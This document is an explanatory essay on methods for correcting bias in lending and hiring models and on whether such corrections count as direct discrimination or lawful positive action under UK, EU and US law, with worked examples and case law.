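The method needs the protected attribute only to calculate the averages. The finished formula S(x; w) contains only the ordinary inputs, so the lender scores applicants without using the attribute. This makes the approach attractive to anyone who wants more equal results but is wary of treating applicants differently by group.

In the two-score example, however, suppose a blind model approves a share h of the high scorers and a share l of the low scorers. It then approves 0.5h + 0.5l of group A and 0.25h + 0.75l of group B. These are equal only if h = l, which means the lender is ignoring the score. To equalise approval rates while still using the score, the model needs another input that separates the groups.

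In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B shop at the supermarket. Suppose that these shares hold at both score levels and that shopping there is unrelated to repayment. A model could approve all the high scorers, plus the low scorers who shop elsewhere. That adds 20 people from group A to the 50 already approved, and 45 people from group B to the 25. Both groups end up with 70 approvals, although the model was never given anyone's group. But 30 low scorers in group B are refused a loan because they shop at the supermarket, while 20 in group A get one because they don't. The lender also makes 65 extra loans to low scorers. If it knew who belonged to group B, it could equalise the approval rates with only 25.

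Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this is a general problem with methods that use the attribute only in training. If the other inputs fully reveal a person's group, such a method can treat the groups differently just as an openly group-specific rule would. If they reveal it only partly, the method favours people who resemble the typical member of the disadvantaged group and penalises members of that group who don't. They also proved that group-specific cut-offs give the highest achievable accuracy for any given gap in selection rates.

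Their first test used artificial hiring data in which past hiring depended only on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained with a fairness constraint nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by rewarding long hair. It rejected some experienced women with short hair whom the employer would previously have hired, and selected some less experienced men with long hair.

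A real hiring model would not use hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers introduced discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs, such as country and field of interest, predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the constrained model favoured fields that more women had chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. On five public datasets, group-specific cut-offs brought selection rates closer together than the constrained model did at the same accuracy.

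The researchers tested only one constraint, so other methods may lose more or less accuracy. The harm within groups comes from blindness itself and is harder to avoid. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the admissions model would create bad incentives. A woman who applied to study machine learning would do worse under a correction meant to help women, which could entrench the imbalance the correction was supposed to reduce.

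An auditor may be able to spot this kind of rule with a method Ferrara describes. It calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess people's group from those contributions. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even when their selection rates are equal. The auditor still needs the protected attribute to train the second model.

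### Changing decisions after scoring

The remaining corrections change how the lender uses the model's scores without changing the model. In the next table, "50 / 0" means the lender approves 50 people who score 0.8 and none who score 0.4. As before, a repaid loan earns £300 and a default costs £700, so the lender gains an average of £100 on each loan to an applicant who scores 0.8 and loses an average of £300 on each loan to one who scores 0.4.

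| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 50 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 67% / 40% | 25% / 10% | £7,500 |
| Equal selection, by approving more of B | 50 / 0 | 25 / 25 | 67% / 60% | 25% / 40% | £0 |
| Equal selection, by approving fewer of A | 25 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 33% / 40% | 12.5% / 10% | £5,000 |
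| Equalised odds | 33.3 / 0 | 25 / 5.6 | 44% / 44% | 17% / 17% | £4,170 |

To match group A's 50 approvals, the lender has to approve 25 of the 75 people in group B who score 0.4. It still refuses all 50 people in group A who have the same score and the same chance of repaying. Those 50 have an obvious complaint, and the treatment question in its simplest form is whether equality law supports it.

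The lender could also satisfy demographic parity by refusing half of the high scorers in group A. Nobody in group B would gain, but the lender would make £5,000 instead of nothing. Both policies satisfy demographic parity, so anyone who imposes it on a profit-seeking lender should also specify who is supposed to benefit.

Equalised odds generally requires some randomness. Hardt and colleagues give each group two cut-offs. The lender approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and holds a lottery for those in between. In the example, high scorers in group A have a two-in-three chance of approval and low scorers in group B have a chance of about 7%, so the last row contains fractions of people. Good borrowers in group A lose far more from this than good borrowers in group B gain. Equal opportunity, a weaker metric, equalises only the true positive rate and needs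 no lottery when scores vary smoothly.

To set the cut-offs, the lender only needs to know how many people in each group had each score and how many of them repaid. It doesn't have to retrain the model or know how it works. But to apply the cut-offs, it has to know every new applicant's group.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would keep under different fairness rules, assuming it breaks even when 82% of its borrowers don't default. With one cut-off for all races, the lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. With one cut-off, Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. These percentages are a poor guide to what a lender would lose today, because the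 scores are more than 20 years old and the researchers counted a default on any account, which was far more common than a default on a new loan.

They also argue that equalised odds rightly puts the burden of poor prediction on the lender. The lender's overall performance is limited by how well its score works for the group it predicts worst, so it has a reason to collect better data about that group. With a single cut-off, a lender can neglect a small group with little effect on its profits.

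Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, correct only borderline decisions. They reason that a prejudiced manager will still hire an outstanding candidate and reject a hopeless one, so prejudice mostly affects people near the cut-off. The developer picks a band of uncertain scores, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. The model's other decisions stand. Using the 0.4 to 0.6 band is equivalent to treating a wrongful refusal as 1.5 times as serious as a wrongful approval in the disadvantaged group, and the reverse in the other group.

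The width of the band strongly affects the result. In the two-score example, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would approve all 100 people in group B and only 50 in group A. Real scores are spread over more values, and Kamiran and colleagues tune the width on separate data. In a more cautious version, the lender compares each borderline applicant with the most similar people from the other group and follows the decision that most of them received. Every version requires knowing the group of each applicant in the band.

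*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) presents a method that adjusts the scores directly. It moves each group's scores towards a shared distribution while keeping the order of people within each group. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the scores move. At 1, in the two-score example, half of group A's high scorers would drop to 0.6 and a third of group B's low scorers would rise to 0.6, so the cut-off of 0.5 would approve 50 people from each group. The method needs at least several hundred people per group to work well. It is more precise than corrections made in training because the lender knows exactly how the ranking will change, whereas changing the data or the objective can overshoot.

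Some corrections made after training do not need the attribute for live decisions. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a page from an online textbook, includes a method for decision trees, which are models that sort people into small categories through a series of tests. The developer uses the attribute once, to work out which categories' decisions to reverse. The altered tree then applies the same rules to everyone, so it is a blind model and has the same limits as other blind models.

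### Changing what the model predicts

Sometimes the problem is the target variable itself, which every method so far accepts, even if some alter its recorded values. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm did not use race, but the researchers had data on patients' race and health, and found that at any given risk score Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

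The problem arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who compared them with recorded costs, even separately for each race, would have found little wrong. Exposing the problem required both race data and a separate measure of health.

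Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold for automatic enrolment. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who received extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the target alone had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained new models on the same patients, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the target and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. That difference is still large, and a model with the new target does not need information about race for training or live decisions.

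Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the team also worked with the algorithm's developer. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. All these figures come from past records, so they show whom a health system would have enrolled, not whether anyone's health improved. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises that the detailed evidence also comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Many health systems, however, relied on similar predictions of cost.

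Developers may be able to catch a biased target before they build the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a tool that compares how readily a model can learn each possible target for Black and for white patients. With data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, it could identify the least biased of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The sample contained equal numbers of Black and white patients, so selecting it required knowing their race.

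This remedy works only when somebody has recorded a better target. The lender in the north–south example trained its model on staff decisions and could switch to actual repayment, which is closer to what it wants to know. But it has repayment records only for the people its staff approved, and those staff turned down 70% of group B.

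## Is it direct discrimination to use the attribute to correct a model?

Suppose the lender equalises its approval rates by approving 25 of the 75 people in group B who score 0.4, while still refusing all 50 people in group A with the same score. One of the 50 sues for direct discrimination. The claimant can do so even if group A is the ethnic majority, because section 13 of the Equality Act and EU law both protect members of every ethnic group. The claimant must show that they were treated less favourably than a comparable person was or would have been, and that a protected characteristic was the reason.

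### Less favourable treatment than whom?

Being refused a loan is plainly less favourable treatment than being granted one. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) also count a smaller pension, lower pay and being turned away from a shop as less favourable treatment. They expect that with algorithms it will usually consist of a poorer score and its consequences.

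Losing a chance of a loan can be enough for discrimination, though the lender might argue that the claimant lost very little because it also refused two thirds of the low scorers in group B. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Birmingham City Council had discriminated against girls by providing fewer grammar school places for them than for boys. The girls had lost a chance that many people valued, and it did not matter that the council had no wish to discriminate.

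Under section 23 of the Act, there must be no material difference between the circumstances of the two people compared. The comparator can be hypothetical. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of an Italian case about how a food delivery platform ranked its riders, reports that the court cited a decree that also allows hypothetical comparisons. The claimant against the lender doesn't need a hypothetical comparator, because twenty-five people in group B got loans with the same score and the same 40% chance of repaying.

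The lender has a better reply if the same score predicts different chances of repayment in the two groups. Suppose the model underestimates group B's chance of repayment, so that a score of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance in group B and a 40% chance in group A. The lender could then argue that the claimant and the successful applicants were not in like circumstances, and that a lower cut-off for group B only corrects the model's error.

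That argument is good as a matter of fairness but legally risky. The lender can point only to a statistical difference between the groups, and in the Test-Achats case the Court of Justice refused to treat men and women as incomparable on the basis of such statistics. That ruling depended on the purpose of one directive, so a court could distinguish it. The lender would be much safer if it could identify what information the model lacked, such as rent payment records, and add it for everybody.

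### Why a good motive is no defence

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), in which a married couple, both aged 61, went swimming at a council pool that admitted people of pensionable age free. Pensionable age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and Mr James had to pay. The council's reason for the policy was to help people who had stopped earning. The Court of Appeal thought this reason decisive and found no discrimination on the ground of sex.

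The House of Lords disagreed by three votes to two. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the question was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. The council could not rely on the difference between pensioners and other people either, because at 61 a person's sex determined whether they were a pensioner.

The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, followed this approach in 2009 in a case about JFS, an oversubscribed Jewish school in London. The school gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, and turned away a boy whose mother had converted in a non-Orthodox ceremony. Although nobody doubted that the school's religious motives were sincere, five of the nine justices held that a test of descent through the mother was a test of ethnic origin, and therefore direct discrimination.

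Sargeant and Magnusson quote two passages from the JFS judgment that apply to the lender. Lord Phillips accepted that giving preference to a minority might sometimes be justified, but said that a policy directly favouring one racial group still discriminates against everyone outside it. Lady Hale wrote that however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". So the lender's wish to undo past discrimination will not help it unless its correction meets the conditions for positive action.

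A "but for" link is not enough for direct discrimination, because the characteristic must also have had a significant influence on the treatment. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of a woman who works at a women-only gym and is fired for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She would not have been in that room but for her sex, yet it was only part of the background to her dismissal. This limit does not help a lender whose software looks up an applicant's group before choosing a cut-off, but it may matter when the lender used the attribute months earlier, to train the model.

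For some characteristics, the claimant would lose anyway. A lender can defend a different cut-off for older applicants if the difference is proportionate. Sargeant and Magnusson cite official guidance that financial firms can use age to price risk because it is linked to the ability to repay a loan, among other things. If an employer lowers its cut-off for disabled applicants, people who are not disabled cannot claim direct discrimination, although someone with a different disability whom the employer did not help might still be able to. Developers therefore have far more freedom to try group-specific cut-offs for disability than for race or sex.

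### When a proxy counts as the characteristic

The council in Eastleigh charged Mr James to swim because he was below pensionable age, and the House of Lords treated that criterion as equivalent to sex. British judges now ask whether a criterion has an "exact correspondence" with the protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* explains that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it, since men over 65 swam free in Eastleigh.

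That test is demanding. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the owners of a Belfast bakery had refused, because of their religious beliefs, to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was not discrimination because of sexual orientation. The owners objected to the message and would have refused it to anyone, and people of every orientation support gay marriage. A postcode or a choice of supermarket corresponds to ethnicity far less closely than that slogan does to sexual orientation.

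The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, and its answers have been uneven. It has held that pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender required extra identification from a customer born outside the EU, and the Court found no such link between country of birth and ethnic origin. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs might be, because some religions require a head covering. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* observes that this second holding goes further than the British test, since somebody could also wear a large sign for political reasons.

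A 2015 ruling goes further. CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria, normally installed meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put every meter six or seven metres up, too high for anyone to read. The company said that people there tampered with meters. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained of discrimination based on ethnic origin.

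The Court of Justice held that people outside an ethnic group can claim discrimination if they suffer the same treatment alongside it. It also held that raising the meters would be direct discrimination if the company had started or continued it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether that was so. One suspicious fact was that the company had raised every customer's meter, including the meters of customers who had never tampered with anything.

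Living in that district did not correspond exactly to being Roma, as Nikolova's own case showed. *CHEZ* therefore recognises a second route to direct discrimination, based on the reason for choosing a criterion. British law has the same two routes. In the JFS case, Lord Mance said that a decision can be direct discrimination because its ground was "inherently racial" or because its reason was "subjectively racial". *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) puts this passage at the centre of the law on algorithms.

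### From testing to group-specific thresholds

If no positive action rule applies, these rules give the following results for the different ways of using race.

| Use of the attribute | Can an applicant's own group change the decision? | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | No | No |
| Training only | No, if the other inputs stay the same | Unsettled, and depends on what the model learned and why |
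| Ordinary input | Yes | Yes, if anybody gets a worse decision because of it |
| Score bonus | Yes | Yes |
| Group-specific threshold | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are the same method. If the lender approves everyone whose score S reaches a threshold τ and adds a bonus b for members of group B, it approves a member of group B when

S + b ≥ τ, which is the same as S ≥ τ − b

so a bonus of 0.1 and a cut-off lowered by 0.1 select the same people. The potential claimants are the members of group A whose scores lie between the two cut-offs. Those who score lower still would have been refused in either group, so they have lost nothing because of their ethnicity. The borderline band of Kamiran and colleagues and the score adjustments of Hacker and colleagues also make decisions depend on an applicant's group, so they face the same objection.

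Who could bring a claim depends on the correction. Under equalised odds, the lender refuses about 17 people in group A who score 0.8 and approves everyone in group B with that score. If it instead equalises selection rates by cutting approvals in group A, it refuses 25 such people and nobody in group B gains. Weerts and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on EU law, note that this kind of levelling down also goes against the Court of Justice's case law. In *Cresco*, which concerned a public holiday that only some religious groups enjoyed, the Court ruled that the employer had to extend the benefit to other workers and could not simply withdraw it. The comparison is not exact, because the Court was deciding what to do about discrimination it had already found. Still, the ruling pushes the lender towards equalising approval rates by approving more people in group B, which costs more and gives low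 scorers in group A a claim.

#### The attribute as an ordinary input

Giving a model the attribute as one input among many can still be discriminatory, although it looks more neutral than a bonus because nobody has decided in advance whom it should help. In a crude example from Finland, a bank's scoring system ignored applicants' income and awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and area. The bank refused credit to a man who would have got it if he had been a woman, the same comparison as in *James v Eastleigh*. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found discrimination on several grounds and prohibited the practice.

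Regulators do not always treat explicit use of a protected attribute as direct discrimination. The Dutch tax authority used citizenship as a risk factor for childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Weerts and colleagues point out that this looks like clear direct discrimination, yet the Dutch data protection authority reasoned as if it were indirect. Because nationality was somewhat relevant to entitlement, the regulator asked whether a less discriminatory factor would have sufficed, such as whether the applicant had a valid residence permit.

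Sargeant and Magnusson cautiously argue that a model that uses a protected attribute may avoid direct discrimination under UK law if the attribute makes it more accurate "without resulting in less favourable treatment for protected individuals". They reason that the law does not forbid anyone to know or consider a protected characteristic. In 2025, they found no UK legal guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions, and no reported UK judgment on algorithmic discrimination comparable to the Finnish one. They advise developers to carefully consider the effects of including an attribute until guidance appears.

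Their condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a blind model gives everyone with a short credit history a score of 0.68, just under the cut-off of 0.7. The lender adds sex as an input, and the model becomes more accurate because women with short histories repay more often than men with short histories. The women now score 0.74 and get loans, while the men score 0.62 and are still refused. Nobody loses a loan they would have got under the blind model, but section 13 compares a person's treatment with that of other people, not with how an earlier model would have treated them. A man with a short history would get the loan if he were a woman. The Act protects men as much as women, so "protected individuals" has to include him.

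So using the attribute when the model makes decisions is safe only if it never disadvantages anyone, and then there is usually little reason to include it. This reading is more useful for models that learn with the attribute but decide without it. Take the motor insurer in the earlier example, whose blind model charged more for large engines only because engine size stood in for sex. If the insurer trains the model on both sex and engine size, the model learns that only sex matters and predicts costs of £600 for men and £400 for women. The insurer can then charge everyone the average, £500. Including sex in training stops engine size from acting as a proxy, so no customer's price depends on their sex, either directly or through engine size.

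#### Training-only use

A fairness penalty is harder to judge. In the supermarket example, the model equalised approval rates without using anyone's group as an input, by refusing loans to low scorers who shopped at a store that group A favoured. A member of group A who shops there can't identify a member of group B with the same inputs who got a loan, because there is none. Shopping there doesn't correspond exactly to membership of group A, since 40% of group B shops there too, so a direct discrimination claim fails on the "inherently racial" route.

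The other route is more promising for the claimant. Shopping habits had nothing to do with repayment, and the model used them only because the lender had trained it to close a gap between ethnic groups. This resembles *CHEZ*, where the question was whether the company chose its practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the people affected. If the comparison is right, even the people whom the correction was meant to help could sue over it. The 30 low scorers in group B whom the model refused for shopping at the same store are in the position of Nikolova, whose shop was in the affected district.

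A lender could argue that *CHEZ* was about stigma. The Court of Justice was concerned that the company had treated a whole district as potential thieves, and a penalty term in a training objective does not imply anything similar about anyone. This argument has some force in EU law, but less in Britain, where *James v Eastleigh* makes the absence of prejudice irrelevant. A penalty would be much easier to defend if it only made the model rely less on a doubtful input, without rewarding or punishing traits unrelated to repayment.

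#### Testing only

A lender that keeps ethnicity in a separate file and uses it to compare results treats no applicant less favourably, so section 13 does not apply. Difficulties can begin when the lender acts on what it finds. If it drops an input or changes the target because of results by ethnicity, some people who would have got a loan from the old model will not get one from the new one. However, the new model still applies the same rule to everybody and need not contain anything chosen to stand in for a group, which makes it very different from the swimming pool case.

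### Can a blind model discriminate directly?

On this account, the law treats a lender who corrects a model more harshly than one who leaves it alone. A group-specific threshold is direct discrimination and cannot be justified, whereas lawyers usually treat the harm done by a blind model as indirect discrimination, which the lender may justify. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) dispute this usual treatment of blind models. They argue that it is undesirable and legally wrong to analyse biased algorithms mainly as indirect discrimination, because some widely used ones may discriminate directly.

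The argument follows the two routes in the JFS case. The inherent route covers a model that relies on an exact proxy. Amazon developed a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning an all-women's college, though it says it never used the tool. Only women lose points this way, so the criterion would count as direct discrimination even under the strict British test. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) compares such a model with a paper form that deducts five points for attending a girls' school. The employer would be liable for the form whatever the person adding up the points was thinking, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason to treat software differently.

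The subjective route is bolder. UK law already treats a manager's unconscious bias as direct discrimination if it influences a decision. Kelly-Lyth reasons that if a model scores the traits of one group more highly because biased people favoured that group in the past, the model has automated their bias, and the employer should be liable for it in the same way. If prejudice explains why staff in the north–south example approved group A twice as often as group B, on this argument the blind model trained on their decisions directly discriminates against group B, even though its only input is area.

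Kelly-Lyth adds a case that fits neither route well. A face recognition system trained mostly on photographs of white men may fail to recognise a Black woman, even though no one chose a proxy and no biased manager was involved. Kelly-Lyth finds it artificial to deny that race and sex are the grounds of the woman's disadvantage.

#### Finding an exact proxy

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* offers a test for the inherent route that a developer or a claimant's lawyer can apply. The inputs must be able to act as a proxy, which requires an inextricable link with the characteristic, and the model must use them as a proxy in a way that gives somebody a worse result. The paper argues that the link has to be deterministic, meaning that the criterion would not apply to this person but for the characteristic, so a strong correlation is not enough.

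A combination of inputs can meet that standard even if each input seems neutral on its own. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. It now has many female graduates, so attendance alone is a weak predictor of sex, but everyone above a certain age who attended is a man. Someone reading a list of the model's inputs would not notice this.

The usual measures of association can miss exact proxies too. The paper gives an example from a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.271. Yet of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband", all but one were men, and of the 2,331 recorded as "wife", all but three were women. The overall figure was low because the other categories, such as "unmarried", contained both sexes. In the same data, all 23 people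 born in Laos were in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, but according to the paper, a court would probably not accept birthplace as a proxy for race here. The sample is tiny, and in *Jyske Finans* the EU Court of Justice refused to presume that people from one country share one ethnic origin.

To test for use, the developer changes the proxy for a particular person, keeps the other inputs the same, and sees whether the decision changes. This is easy for "husband" and "wife" but very hard for skin colour in a photograph, because thousands of pixels carry the information and the developer would need pairs of pictures that differ in nothing else. The paper covers only the inherent route because the cases on unconscious bias give no clear test that anyone could adapt for a machine.

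#### Objections

The subjective route has the weaker foundation. Most social data reflect some prejudice, so if every model trained on the results of past prejudice discriminates directly, few cases of indirect discrimination may remain. Kelly-Lyth acknowledges this problem and gives an example. Slow speech may predict good sales figures because it helps to sell, or because clients prefer men and men speak more slowly. In the second case the model is predicting whom clients will like, and an employer cannot defend discrimination by pointing to its customers' tastes. Nobody can tell from the model's accuracy which case applies. Kelly-Lyth answers that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination was always blurred, and that the obscurity of human motives used to hide this. That is true, but it gives little help to a developer who needs to know whether a model is lawful.

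Others deny that such cases are direct discrimination. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) reports the view that direct discrimination arises only if the decision-maker's own explicit or implicit bias influences the model. Sampling errors and historical bias would then not count. Campbell and Smith's general theory, in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2022), is that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. They were not writing about software, but a lender that buys a blind model and trusts it would seem not to regard anyone's ethnicity as a factor in its decisions.

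In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) study systems that withhold a prediction from the human decision-maker, or attach a warning to it, when the model is too uncertain. Models are often less certain about groups with little training data, so such a system may flag members of these groups more often. Sargeant and colleagues accept the argument of Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth in principle but doubt that it applies here, because uncertainty also depends on data quality and model fit, and is too loosely connected with ethnicity or sex. They think indirect discrimination is the likelier claim, but say the question remains open.

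A remedy for indirect discrimination can easily become direct discrimination, as an example from the same paper shows. Sargeant and colleagues list "group-conditional thresholds" among the less discriminatory alternatives that an organisation should consider. These set a different limit on uncertainty for each group, so two applicants with equally uncertain predictions could go through different procedures because of their ethnicity. If the procedure is worse for one of them, as the paper argues it can be, that applicant has a claim of direct discrimination of the kind *James v Eastleigh* supports.

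#### An argument that cuts both ways

A wider definition of direct discrimination covers more biased models, but also more of the corrections made to them. A court that examines why a model relies on neutral inputs will do so for the supermarket as readily as for the all-women's college. In the experiment by Lipton and colleagues, a model trained under a fairness constraint favoured people with long hair because women tended to have it. If a model that marks down women's colleges treats women less favourably because of their sex, a model that marks down short hair seems to do the same to men.

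Under a narrow definition, neither kind of model directly discriminates, provided that it is blind. Group-specific thresholds are still direct discrimination on any of these views. On Campbell and Smith's account, a lender that studies a model's bias and lowers the cut-off for the ethnic group it disadvantages directly discriminates, because it has taken ethnicity into account, while a lender that unthinkingly runs a biased model does not.

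The argument of Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth nevertheless means that leaving the present model alone is no longer the cautious choice for the lender. The model may be directly discriminatory, and accuracy and commercial need would then be no defence. The lender would do best to remove the cause, for instance by training the model on repayment instead of past staff decisions, because a group-specific threshold would answer one claim of direct discrimination but give rise to another.

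### Why American advice differs

Much of the technical literature assumes US law, where the nearest equivalent of direct discrimination is called disparate treatment. According to Kelly-Lyth's 2025 comparison, disparate treatment requires intention or an explicit classification, and lawyers dispute whether it covers implicit bias. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* explains that most American scholars have therefore assumed a model avoids disparate treatment if and only if it is blind to the protected attribute.

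Correcting for race is legally risky in the US too. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all the successful candidates were white. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) concludes that an algorithm favouring a disadvantaged group would now probably be illegal in the US.

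The law professors Pauline Kim and Deborah Hellman, both writing before the Harvard ruling, thought the law allowed more use of protected attributes. Kim argued that a developer who repairs a biased model before using it takes nothing from anyone, whereas New Haven's firefighters had already taken their exam. Hellman argued that it is not disparate treatment for a model to use race to decide which other facts are informative about a person.

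Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. But federal agencies are now less likely to act against American firms that leave a disparity alone, and firms that use race to correct one face a greater risk of losing in court.

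## Is a correction positive action or the prevention of discrimination?

If a refused applicant from group A sues over a correction that benefited group B, the lender could argue that the correction was positive action, which the law permits as an exception to equal treatment. Or it could argue that the correction favoured nobody, because the old model discriminated against group B and the correction ended that discrimination.

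The answer matters because positive action is generally optional and courts review it strictly, whereas avoiding discrimination is a duty. The lender therefore takes a legal risk by correcting the model if the correction counts as positive action, and by leaving the model alone if the correction counts as prevention.

The Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1986, in a case about Bilka-Kaufhaus, a German department store whose pension scheme excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women. The Court held that the store had to justify the exclusion but had no duty to design the scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. The equality directives likewise allow but do not require member states to adopt positive action, and Weerts and colleagues note in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that some national positive action laws do not cover the private sector.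 A private lender in one of those countries may only be able to argue that its correction prevents discrimination.

### What EU law accepts as positive action

The leading cases are about jobs for women. Eckhard Kalanke and a female colleague applied for the same section manager post in Bremen, and their employer considered them equally qualified. Bremen's law gave priority to women in pay grades where they held fewer than half the posts, so she got the job. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this, because the rule gave women "absolute and unconditional priority" and aimed at equal results instead of equal opportunities.

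Two years later, in *Marschall* (1997), the Court approved a very similar rule. North Rhine-Westphalia also promoted the woman when two candidates were equally qualified and women were under-represented, but it made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. Lawyers call this a saving clause. The Court accepted the rule because the clause entitled every man to an objective assessment of his own situation.

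*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship in Sweden, where rules required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the gap between them was very large. The Court rejected this rule, even if it applied to only a small number of posts. But it said an employer could prefer the woman if the two candidates had "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits" and each candidate's personal situation was assessed.

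The Court has been more lenient about earlier stages of a career. In *Badeck* (2000), it let the German state of Hesse reserve at least half of its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented, and guarantee interviews to women who met the requirements for a post. These measures gave women a better chance to compete for jobs without deciding who got them.

EU lawmakers have since adopted the *Marschall* formula in the 2022 directive on company boards. If two candidates are equally qualified, a listed company that misses its target must prefer the one of the under-represented sex, unless exceptional reasons favour the other. This is a rare case in which EU law requires positive action.

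National bodies apply similar limits. In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found the programme incompatible with the law. The Institute approved a version restricted to disciplines where fewer than 35% of academics were women.

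### Testing a fairness constraint against these conditions

No EU court has yet applied these conditions to a machine learning model. Nearly all the case law concerns sex and employment, so it is also uncertain how the conditions would apply to ethnicity and loans. The two-score example still shows where the difficulties are.

To equalise approval rates, the lender approves 25 people in group B who score 0.4 and refuses all 50 people in group A with the same score. This correction satisfies *Abrahamsson*, because nobody loses out to a less qualified applicant. But it fails under *Kalanke*, because no member of group A with that score can get a loan, whatever their circumstances. Under equalised odds, the lender refuses about 17 people in group A who score 0.8 and approves about six in group B who score 0.4. That correction fails under both cases, because the preference is automatic and favours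 less qualified applicants.

Weerts and colleagues argue that when base rates differ between groups, any method that aims for demographic parity or equalised odds has to treat some people with similar risks differently, even without an explicit group-specific threshold. They call the result a hidden quota and think it is unlikely to pass review as positive action.

Hacker and colleagues suggest that making the correction earlier might help legally. They read *Badeck* as favouring changes to the training data or the training objective, which a developer makes before candidates are ranked, and *Marschall* as governing the reordering of candidates who are already ranked. But they doubt that this distinction is justified, since a correction made in training can overshoot and hurt the other group more.

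The analogy with *Badeck* is also doubtful because the women in that case won an interview or a training place, and a later decision settled who got the job. A loan model corrected during training still makes the final decision on the loan. The analogy is much better for software that chooses whom to interview, regardless of when the developer corrects it.

#### Are 0.90 and 0.92 equal merit?

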